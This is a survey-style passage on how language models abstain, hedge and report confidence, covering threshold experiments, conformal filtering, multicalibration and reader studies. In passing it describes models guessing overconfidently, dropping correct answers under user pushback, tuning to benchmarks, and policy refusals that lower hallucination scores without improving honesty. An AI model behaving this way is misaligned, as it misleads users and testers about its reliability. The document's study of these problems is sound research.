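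On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the time by default, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% of the time, and 35.5% of its answers were wrong. That is a large improvement, but its answers scored an average of 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 points for abstaining. GPT-5 mini still answered too often, as did the four larger models.

Of the three parts of the prompt, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. Asking for confidence kept the models from abstaining indiscriminately. The effect of a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain varied widely by model. It cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered to 29%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% and a small Llama model answered 0.2%.

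Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates a model's response to the threshold from its response to the wording around it. The main experiments use 12 versions of four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", this rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but lowered it by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

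Some individual decisions were inconsistent with any fixed set of beliefs. A model that abstains at a threshold of 50% should also abstain at 75%, since the question and the model's knowledge are the same. One model broke this pattern on 40% of the questions, though the average across models was 13.5%.

Other changes in wording affected the abstention rate far more than the threshold did. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that permitted abstaining without giving a threshold raised the rate to 55%.

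Difficulty estimating their chances of being right can't fully explain why the models didn't follow the threshold. Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked them whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Some models also put considerable weight on their own opinion of the answer, so the test doesn't fully isolate the failure to follow the threshold.

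Training helped only in part. Moon trained one model to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered over 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds, but it also lost its caution when given the same instruction.

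The alternative is to take the decision away from the model. Moon had the models answer every question, adjusted their P(True) scores to match their record, and let a separate program withhold the answers below the threshold:

| Threshold | Program: coverage | Program: selective accuracy | "I abstain" line: coverage | "I abstain" line: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
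| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

As the threshold rose, the program's coverage fell, as it must, and its selective accuracy rose. With the "I abstain" line, both stayed roughly flat. At the 50% threshold, the program answered over six times as many questions as the model did with that line and earned clearly more points, but at stricter thresholds the gains were small or uncertain. The program also needs questions with known answers to calibrate its scores, and a calibration from one set of questions can fail on another.

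Moon's results come from small models, but eight others with up to 32 billion parameters also responded little to a higher threshold, with abstention changing by between −0.6 and 4.8 points. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, as did GPT-4o in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, but these models did not treat the number as an exact cutoff. A user who asks a model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident therefore can't rely on it to do so.

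### Abstention as a sign of ignorance

An abstention keeps a doubtful answer from the reader. She can also take it as a sign that the model probably doesn't have the answer and that she should look elsewhere, but how reliable that sign is depends on why the model abstained.

Making a model guess after it abstains shows how much its silence reveals. If abstaining reflects ignorance, the withheld guesses should be right much less often than the model's guesses overall. These figures follow from the published results:

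| Model and instruction | All questions, if it had to guess: share right | Questions it abstained on: share right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, no instruction | 22% | about 9% |
| GPT-5 mini on obscure facts, with I-CALM's prompt | 45% | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini on obscure facts, told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 48% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on obscure facts, same instruction | 57% | 31% |
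| OLMo 3 7B, with Moon's "I abstain" line | at most 34% | 32% |

(The first row compares two separate runs. The next three use results from Zong and colleagues.)

When invited to abstain, OLMo 3 did so on 483 of 500 questions, though it could have answered about 155 of those correctly. An abstention lowered the chance that the model had the answer by at most two percentage points, so it was almost worthless as evidence. GPT-5 mini's abstentions were far more informative under one prompt than under the other, so even for a single model, the meaning of "I don't know" depends on the instructions it received. Users often can't see those instructions, because the company that runs a chatbot usually writes some of them.

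A model can also abstain because of a problem with the question. For example, nobody can give a birthday that isn't listed anywhere, and a question about "the bank" may not specify which bank. According to Moon, AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) measures abstention on unanswerable questions. AA-Omniscience tests a different skill, since all its questions have answers. A model could be good at detecting that a question lacks a necessary detail and still answer confidently when it doesn't have the relevant fact, or the reverse. Zong and colleagues distinguish both of these cases from refusals for safety reasons.

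People also often refuse to answer on policy grounds. Zong and colleagues imagine someone who has been injured and asks how long she has to file a claim. A friend who is a corporate lawyer may well know the deadline but may decline to answer because professional rules forbid advising outside the places where the friend is licensed. A chatbot that replies "I can't give legal advice" leaves her in the same position, except that she can't easily ask whether it is unable to answer or is following a policy.

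Such a rule can distort both the user's inference and the test scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is asked 100 medical questions. It answers 80, getting 64 right, and abstains on the other 20 because it is unsure. If it had to guess on those 20, it would get 2 right. The developer then adds a rule against giving advice on doses, which makes the model refuse 30 of the questions it used to answer, including 24 it had answered correctly.

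| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / no answer | 64 / 16 / 20 | 40 / 10 / 50 |
| Selective accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Hallucination rate | 44% | 17% |
| Net score | 48 | 30 |
| Unanswered questions the model could get right | 10% | 52% |

The hallucination rate falls by more than half, though the model is no better at recognizing what it doesn't know. When the model declined to answer before, it almost certainly lacked the answer, but now its declining is no more informative than a coin toss. A tester who saw only the hallucination rate would conclude that the model had become more honest. AA-Omniscience can be distorted in this way because it has questions on health and law, and its "not attempted" group includes every reply without an answer, whatever the reason.

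Selective accuracy stays at 80% in this example only because the refused answers were right as often as the rest. The refusals therefore don't directly undermine trust in the remaining answers, but once the rule is in place, testers have no answers about doses to check. If the model later answers a question about doses, perhaps because a user phrased it unusually, its overall record gives little reason to believe that answer.

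Counting abstentions takes judgement, so two tests may report different abstention rates for the same replies. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted many replies as abstentions even though they never plainly said the model was abstaining. For one reasoning model, it counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simple rule that looked for such a statement in the first sentence counted 1%.

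Developers could remove much of the ambiguity by having a model give its reason for declining, such as "I don't know", "the question doesn't specify enough" or "I'm not allowed to answer that". Testers could then score each kind of reply separately. They would also need to check the stated reasons, because a model trained to be cautious might say "I don't know" to a question it could have answered. They could check the "I don't know" replies by asking the model to guess.

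## Whether tested reliability carries over to new questions

When Artificial Analysis dropped the easiest questions from AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. Calibration and selective accuracy also depend on both the model and the questions, so a user who asks about other things may get quite different results.

### The same model on different questions

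Suppose a model has given 1,000 confident answers, 900 about common topics and 100 about rare ones. It got 98% of the first group right and 70% of the second, for a total of 882 + 70 = 952 right answers, or about 95%. But a user who asks only about rare topics will find about 30% of the model's confident answers wrong, roughly six times the overall error rate of 5%.

| Share of confident answers about rare topics | Selective accuracy |
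|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 25% | 91% |
| 50% | 84% |
| All | 70% |

If the model marks all these answers "95%", it is almost perfectly calibrated on the original mixture, even though it is overconfident by 25 points on rare topics. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. A model could be underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, and still be perfectly calibrated over the two topics combined.

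A tester can look for such differences by splitting the record by rarity, if she thinks to do so, but few of the answers will be on rare topics. A sample of 59 confident answers, the number needed earlier to rule out a 5% error rate, would include only about six. To collect 59 answers on rare topics from the same mixture, she would have to draw about 590 confident answers.

### What models learn when they train on their own record

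Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested whether a model can learn to judge its own chances of answering any question correctly. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model read a question and its options and produced a confidence score before answering. Training moved the score towards the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, which the researchers call its accuracy on that question.

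They kept whole categories out of the training. For example, the models trained on surgery and anatomy but not on ophthalmology. On the new categories, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the percentages that the models stated before training. (Part of the difference may come from the method, since the trained scores came from a probe.)

This looks like a general ability to recognize ignorance, but Yax and colleagues also compared the scores with the consistency of each model's answers:

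consistency = 1 − entropy / ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score that follows consistency will therefore be high for an error the model makes every time.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations on new categories were:

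| Trained and tested on | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%) on the medical questions, even though it scored lower than that on many of them because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

The arithmetic result is better because the sums in the new category fell between easier and harder ones from the training. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine questions, the models' confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 individual test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy on those that resembled the training questions and closer to consistency on those that did not.

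The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to follow accuracy later, and only on questions similar to those in training. Yax and colleagues compare the second skill to that of an outsider who has watched the model answer similar questions. In line with this comparison, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found in *Masked by Consensus* that, on standard tests, classifiers using a model's own internal states predicted its correctness no better than classifiers using another model's.

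A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is still useful, and consistency is a better guide when the model is more competent. But on unfamiliar topics, training did not remove semantic entropy's weakness with repeated errors. The experiment tested only small models answering without reasoning, so larger models that reason first may do better.

### Removing claims until a target is met

Conformal methods use a checked sample to set a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply them to long answers by removing doubtful claims:

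1. Collect questions of the kind that users will ask. Split the model's answer to each one into separate claims and check every claim.
2. Give each claim a confidence score. One of their scores counts how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question five more times.
3. For each answer, find its safe threshold, the lowest score from which every cutoff removes all the false claims.
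4. Sort the safe thresholds of the n answers from lowest to highest. For a target of 1 − α, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In every new answer, remove the claims that score below the chosen threshold.

With 49 checked answers and a target of 80%, the tester chooses the 40th-lowest threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 49, its safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 50th among all 50. It therefore has a 40 in 50 chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case no false claim survives. This reasoning assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, meaning that the new question could have swapped places with any of the checked ones.

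The proof holds even if the confidence scores are random, but the threshold would then have to be so high that little of any answer would be left. With real scores, removing about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies raised the share with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method kept the description of his career but removed his date of birth and three supposed award nominations.

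Stricter targets can remove most of an answer's claims. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) set a 90% target for GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. Filtering with the standard scores kept 24% of the claims on average, and a better combination of scores kept 39%. An answer with no claims left counts as free of errors, so a high success rate may partly reflect empty answers.

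Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary so that most answers keep at least 70% of their claims, and they report the resulting probability to the reader. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, their method removed nearly the whole answer at a 90% target but kept nearly all of it at 63%. Much as in the case for hedging, the reader gets a fuller answer with a stated probability.

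Removing claims doesn't help when an answer contains only one claim. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme instead make the claim vaguer until it meets the target. If a model's answers to "What is the largest US city?" include Los Angeles and New York, it might reply "a coastal city". That is true, but someone who wanted the name still has to look it up.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

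The 80% in these guarantees is the share of questions overall, so it can hide differences between topics. Suppose 90% of questions are about common topics, and filtered answers to them are error-free 85% of the time. The other 10% are about rare topics, and filtered answers to them are error-free only 35% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%, so the method meets its target even though most filtered answers about rare topics contain errors.

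Cherian and colleagues found this unevenness in biographies of 8,516 people. Their target allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the confidence scores were too weak for a useful guarantee of none. How often the standard method met that target depended on how often the subject's Wikipedia page was viewed. They corrected this by setting stricter thresholds for rarely viewed subjects, which removed more claims, and looser ones for popular subjects. The same problem occurs outside language models. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, a 2026 study of Alzheimer's forecasts, the guarantee held on average but failed for high-risk patients.

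*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that a tester with a finite sample can't get a guarantee for each question unless she makes strong assumptions. Checked answers to other questions show how often the method fails on those questions, but she can't infer from them how hard the next question is without assuming something about what it shares with the ones she checked.

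Even average reliability can fall below the target if the new questions or answers differ from the checked ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced some true claims in biographies with plausible false ones, and the share of answers without errors dropped sharply below the target. When they put a similar proportion of false claims into the checked sample, the method met its target again but left many more answers empty.

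One precaution is to withhold the guarantee from unusual questions. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on translating instructions into formal logic, measures how far each new instruction is from the checked ones and sets aside those that are too far. It acknowledges that no such filter can detect every change. A question may look ordinary and still concern something the model has learned wrongly.

### Calibration within groups

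Multicalibration requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy at each level of confidence within each of many groups of questions. The groups can overlap, so one question can count as both "mathematics" and "high-school level". Multicalibration is close to Dawid's stricter test, except that the tester also corrects the failures she finds.

In Detommaso and colleagues' basic procedure, a program searches for the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, giving more weight to combinations that cover more answers. It changes those scores to match the observed accuracy, then searches again, because the correction may have made the scores for an overlapping group less accurate. It stops when all remaining errors are small. In the example above, the program would lower the 95% scores on rare topics to 70%, and a reader who accepts only answers above 90% would no longer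 accept those answers.

How well the correction works depends on the list of groups. Detommaso and colleagues form groups by clustering similar questions and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. A longer list protects more users, but smaller groups contain fewer checked answers, so the program may correct for chance variation.

A group that nobody listed can still hide large errors. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, corrected confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers by topic. On computer security, the answers with 70% to 80% confidence then looked well calibrated. But the accuracy of these answers depended heavily on whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options:

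| Computer-security answers at 70–80% confidence | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| The rest | 76.4% | 90.6% |

Adding groups based on features of the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions, compared with using topics alone. Reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics, even though the program had no information about the topics. Such groups may carry over to new subjects better than a list of subjects does, but the features still have to be listed, and no list can include every feature that might matter to a user.

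### Long answers

A record for single claims can also mislead someone who relies on a long answer. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

| Number of claims | All true, at 95% each | All true, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

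For a 95% chance that all 20 claims are true, each would need a chance of about 99.7%. A reader can still rely on the 95% if they need only one of the facts, but not if they are following a chain of 20 steps where any mistake spoils the conclusion.

Claims in a real answer are seldom independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of its biography may be false. In an extreme case, 95% of answers would be entirely true and 5% entirely false. The chance of an answer without errors would then be 95% instead of 36%, even though an average of one claim in 20 would still be false. So a tester has to check whole answers to find out how often they are entirely right.

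Confidence that works on short answers may also work less well on claims within long ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two families of models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. But in 100 claims from biographies, confidence was only modestly higher for claims the evidence supported than for claims it contradicted. The trivia figures are imprecise because they rest on nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other, but the contrast is a reason to test each kind of answer separately.

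### When the model or its settings change

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, and the old model's record of reliability may not hold for the new one. Chen and colleagues set a threshold using checked claims from GPT-4, then applied it to answers from the smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without errors could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Reliability can also change within one model family. As described earlier, near-certain answers were right much less often after raw models had been trained into assistants.

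Smaller changes can matter too. A company may store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, or change the temperature setting, which controls how strongly the model favours the most probable option. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested both changes on eight small models. For each multiple-choice question, a conformal method produced a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

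On one difficult test, with the models running at low precision and low temperature, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when the threshold came from the same settings. With the same models and questions but thresholds from the other 11 combinations of settings, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

Changing the temperature can make the method drop the right answer, even though the model still ranks the options in the same order. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the method keeps every option above 25%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The method now drops the second option, which could be the right one.

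The effect varied widely between models and tests, and some mismatches even made the sets too cautious. A developer can protect against known changes by finding a threshold for each combination of settings and using the most cautious one, although this makes the sets larger. A model update is harder to prepare for because the developer can't collect the new model's answers before it exists, so the safest course is to repeat the test after each update.

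### Pressure from the user

Tests usually ask a neutral question once, whereas a user may suggest an answer, object to the reply or insist. Even neutral rewording has some effect. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same fixed answers, confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

Misleading text can have a much larger effect. In the experiment by Kim, Kim and Thorne described earlier, false explanations made GPT-3.5 more confident and less accurate. A user who includes a mistaken argument in her question gives the model much the same kind of input. The experiment used an older model and didn't test repeated objections, so it can't show how much insistence alone would sway a current model.

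Suppose 95 of a model's 100 confident answers are right, but it abandons a tenth of the right ones when the user objects. If it also keeps its five errors, about 85 of its final answers are right. The 95% accuracy rate would then apply only to its first replies. Eyewitness research has found that a witness's confidence is most informative before anyone has reacted to her choice. A user could likewise ask the model for an answer and a confidence level before giving her own opinion.

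### Tuning to a benchmark

Developers compete on public tests, so a good record may reflect preparation for the test. In the simplest case, a model memorizes the answers to published questions. Jackson and colleagues released only some of the questions in AA-Omniscience, which allows a check for memorization, since a model that had memorized the released questions should do better on them than on the private ones.

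In the comparison mentioned earlier, Artificial Analysis found that average scores on the two parts were almost the same, though very slightly lower on the public questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, so models that did well on one part nearly always did well on the other. This is good evidence against widespread memorization, but the average could hide a small advantage for a particular model.

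Comparing scores on the public and private parts does not rule out other kinds of tuning. Because Jackson and colleagues wrote the questions with an automated system, a developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The model might learn which of the test's topics it tends to get wrong, or how often to abstain when a prompt warns against guessing. Either would raise its score on both parts.

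The first possibility is plausible because the models Yax and colleagues trained learned to predict their own accuracy mainly on questions close to the training data. A model trained that way could be well calibrated on both parts of AA-Omniscience and still be confidently wrong about a user's local history or an unusual drug. To check for this, a tester would need questions from a different source, on other topics, and without the instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong.

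## How people read confidence, hedges and refusals

A model's confidence can stay reliable on new questions and still not help a reader who responds to it badly. A reader who would believe an answer with or without its hedge isn't trusting selectively. Confidence signals should therefore be tested on readers, and the best evidence is their decisions: how often they accept right answers, how often they accept wrong ones, and how often they end up right.

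### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. In the first experiment, 122 people saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

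| Model | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of this information reached the readers, who could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. On the exam questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

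In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, so they understood the phrases. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

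The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which they happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones than with the models' default explanations. But no participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on such a model's hedges.

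Participants' better beliefs did not make their own answers more accurate. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy either. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they had only their own limited knowledge to find a better one.

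### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web when in doubt. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine, and half of these answers were wrong. For the first of these three groups, the AI never hedged. For the second, it began half its answers with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for the third, it began half with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

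Participants got 64% of the questions right when the AI never hedged, 73% when it used first-person hedges and 68% when it used impersonal ones. Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. People without any AI got 74% right, so on these questions the hedges did little more than undo the harm from using a very unreliable AI.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right:

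| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group: answer without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group: answer with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group: answer without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group: answer with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

(These estimates have wide margins of error and come from separate statistical models, so they don't average exactly to the overall figures.)

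When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 44% to 52%. The other 48% still gave the AI's false answer, although some would have done so anyway, since 35% of people without AI chose it. Hedging therefore prevented only some of the errors the AI caused.

When a wrong answer had no hedge, the first-person group also did better than the group that never saw hedges, by 44% to 33%. If that difference is real, some of the benefit came from general wariness towards the AI rather than selective trust. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the group that never saw hedges and 3.4 for the impersonal group.

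Participants disagreed about why the AI hedged. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to seem human, avoid liability or follow a rule about medical advice. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to doubt that particular answer.

### One phrase, many probabilities

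When a phrase is almost all that people have to go on, they respond to it much more strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on an AI after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share of people who relied on the AI |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
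| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The medical hedges had no comparable effect. The medical answers also came with explanations and links, which may have outweighed a few words of doubt at the beginning. That would fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding that a longer explanation makes an answer more believable.

Averages like these also hide disagreement between readers, and even a single reader does not take a phrase to mean one exact probability. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers that GPT-5 mini wrote with varying degrees of certainty, and to give the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have in each answer. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi.

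Different readers also gave different ranges, some of which did not overlap. The real disagreement is probably larger, because the researchers excluded people whose ranges for the strongest phrases began below 40% or whose ranges for the weakest ended above 60%. Some of those people were presumably careless, but others may have sincerely read the phrases in an unusual way, and a chatbot can't exclude such readers.

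Psychologists studied how people read hedges long before chatbots, notably in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability terms official meanings, such as at least 66% for "likely" and at least 90% for "very likely". In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported that people in 24 countries who read sentences with these terms consistently took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

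A reader who treats a chatbot's phrases this way gives its confident answers too little credence and its doubtful ones too much. A published glossary may not solve the problem, since readers misread the IPCC's phrases even though it had one. A chatbot's phrases are even harder to interpret, because a model may not consistently use the same hedge for the same level of internal confidence.

### The same hedge in another language

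Hedging customs differ between languages, so a phrase that warns an English reader may sound merely polite in Japanese. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested this with 45 speakers of both English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, with the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

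The Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English at every level of expressed confidence. When asked to express its confidence, GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do. But readers discounted those hedges, so the extra caution protected them less than it would in English.

To estimate the risk, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of such answers that people relied on:

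| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers people relied on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |

The last column is a calculation, not an observed rate of people accepting false answers. It multiplies error rates on exam questions by reliance rates on geography questions, and assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. It covers only strongly worded answers, which were less common in Japanese, so it does not show that Japanese users accept more errors overall.

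Terranova and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern. When the AI used strong phrases, Japanese readers thought it was less confident than readers in the other six languages did. The two results are compatible because the questions were different. A Japanese reader may think an AI sounds only moderately sure and still rely on it, if moderate language is normal for a speaker who knows the answer. This is a reason to measure what readers do as well as how they interpret the words.

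### Why confident speakers persuade

Listeners often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. This saves them the effort of checking, and it is sensible when speakers who know more are also more confident. But it also gives speakers who bluff an advantage over those who admit their doubts.

According to Rathi and colleagues, people tend to rely more on a plain statement, such as "The answer is", than on one with a phrase that stresses certainty. This fits van Elswyk's view that a speaker who states something plainly signals that she knows it. If a chatbot states its guesses plainly by default, it presents them in the form that readers trust most.

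People penalize overconfidence once they discover it. In an experiment that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007, mock jurors judged two witnesses. One was confident about everything, while the other was confident about the main facts but unsure about a minor detail. At first, the jurors found the more confident witness more credible. When they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about the detail, they preferred the one who had been unsure about it.

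The result suggests that people can practise selective trust when they see a speaker's errors next to her confidence. Chatbot users rarely see both. They usually ask because they don't know the answer, and a false date or a slightly wrong dose may never come to light. Suppose 95% of a model's confident answers are right and a user checks one in ten. She will find an error about once in every 200 confident answers:

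0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

By then she may not remember how confident the model sounded.

The feedback that users do get may make them more cautious about AI in general. In an experiment described below, several participants said they checked an AI's answers because earlier chatbots had misled them, and some became suspicious when its links didn't work. This caution is useful, but it doesn't help a user judge whether a particular model's confident answers are better than its other answers.

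### How people react to "I am unable to answer"

Abstention requires less of readers because it gives them no doubtful answer to believe, but they may dislike it so much that developers avoid it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each evaluate 18 AI replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The AI declined to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. When it declined, it said "I am unable to answer that question", either with no reason or with a brief one, such as having found conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers it did give were false.

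Participants were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with abstentions. They rated false answers 0.8 points less accurate than right ones on a five-point scale, so they had some sense of which answers were doubtful, but they still preferred a false answer to none. Satisfaction with an unexplained abstention averaged 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when the AI abstained twice, but made no reliable difference when it abstained four times.

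Nahar and colleagues point out that if developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, an unsure model could receive more reward for guessing than for abstaining. The scoring rules of public tests already favour guessing, and user ratings would add to that incentive.

Ratings of the whole system were less harsh and did not differ significantly between the groups, so a few abstentions did not noticeably lower people's overall opinion of the AI. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the AI that never abstained. They were also worse at telling right answers from false ones, so the users who most dislike abstention may be among those who most need its protection from false answers.

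In the same experiment, an AI's abstentions did not make people trust its other answers more. Participants were right not to trust them more, because half of the answers were false whether or not the AI abstained. But a user would see much the same pattern of replies from a model such as Gemini 4 Carbon, which is willing to abstain and has high selective accuracy. If she reacts as these participants did, she won't infer from its abstentions that its answers are more reliable, and will need to learn this from a published record.

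### When calibrated confidence is not enough

Even a reader who interprets a confidence level as the developer intended may not know how to combine it with her own judgement. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that even perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent people from making the best decisions if they trust a prediction more when its confidence is higher. Their theory covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease, and the same reasoning applies to whether an answer is right.

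Suppose a model gives 400 answers, half at 60% confidence and half at 80%. Before the reader sees the model's confidence, she finds some of the answers plausible and doubts the others. The invented table below has 100 answers in each cell and shows how many are right:

| | Model is 60% confident | Model is 80% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Reader doubts the answer | 48 | 88 |
| Reader finds it plausible | 72 | 72 |

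The model is perfectly calibrated, since 120 of its 200 answers at 60% confidence are right, as are 160 of its 200 at 80%. The reader's judgement is also informative, because 72% of the answers she finds plausible are right, compared with 68% of those she doubts.

Oddly, only 72 answers are right in the cell where the model and the reader are both confident, possibly because both have learned the same popular misconceptions. When the model is confident about something the reader doubts, it may be a surprising but well-documented fact.

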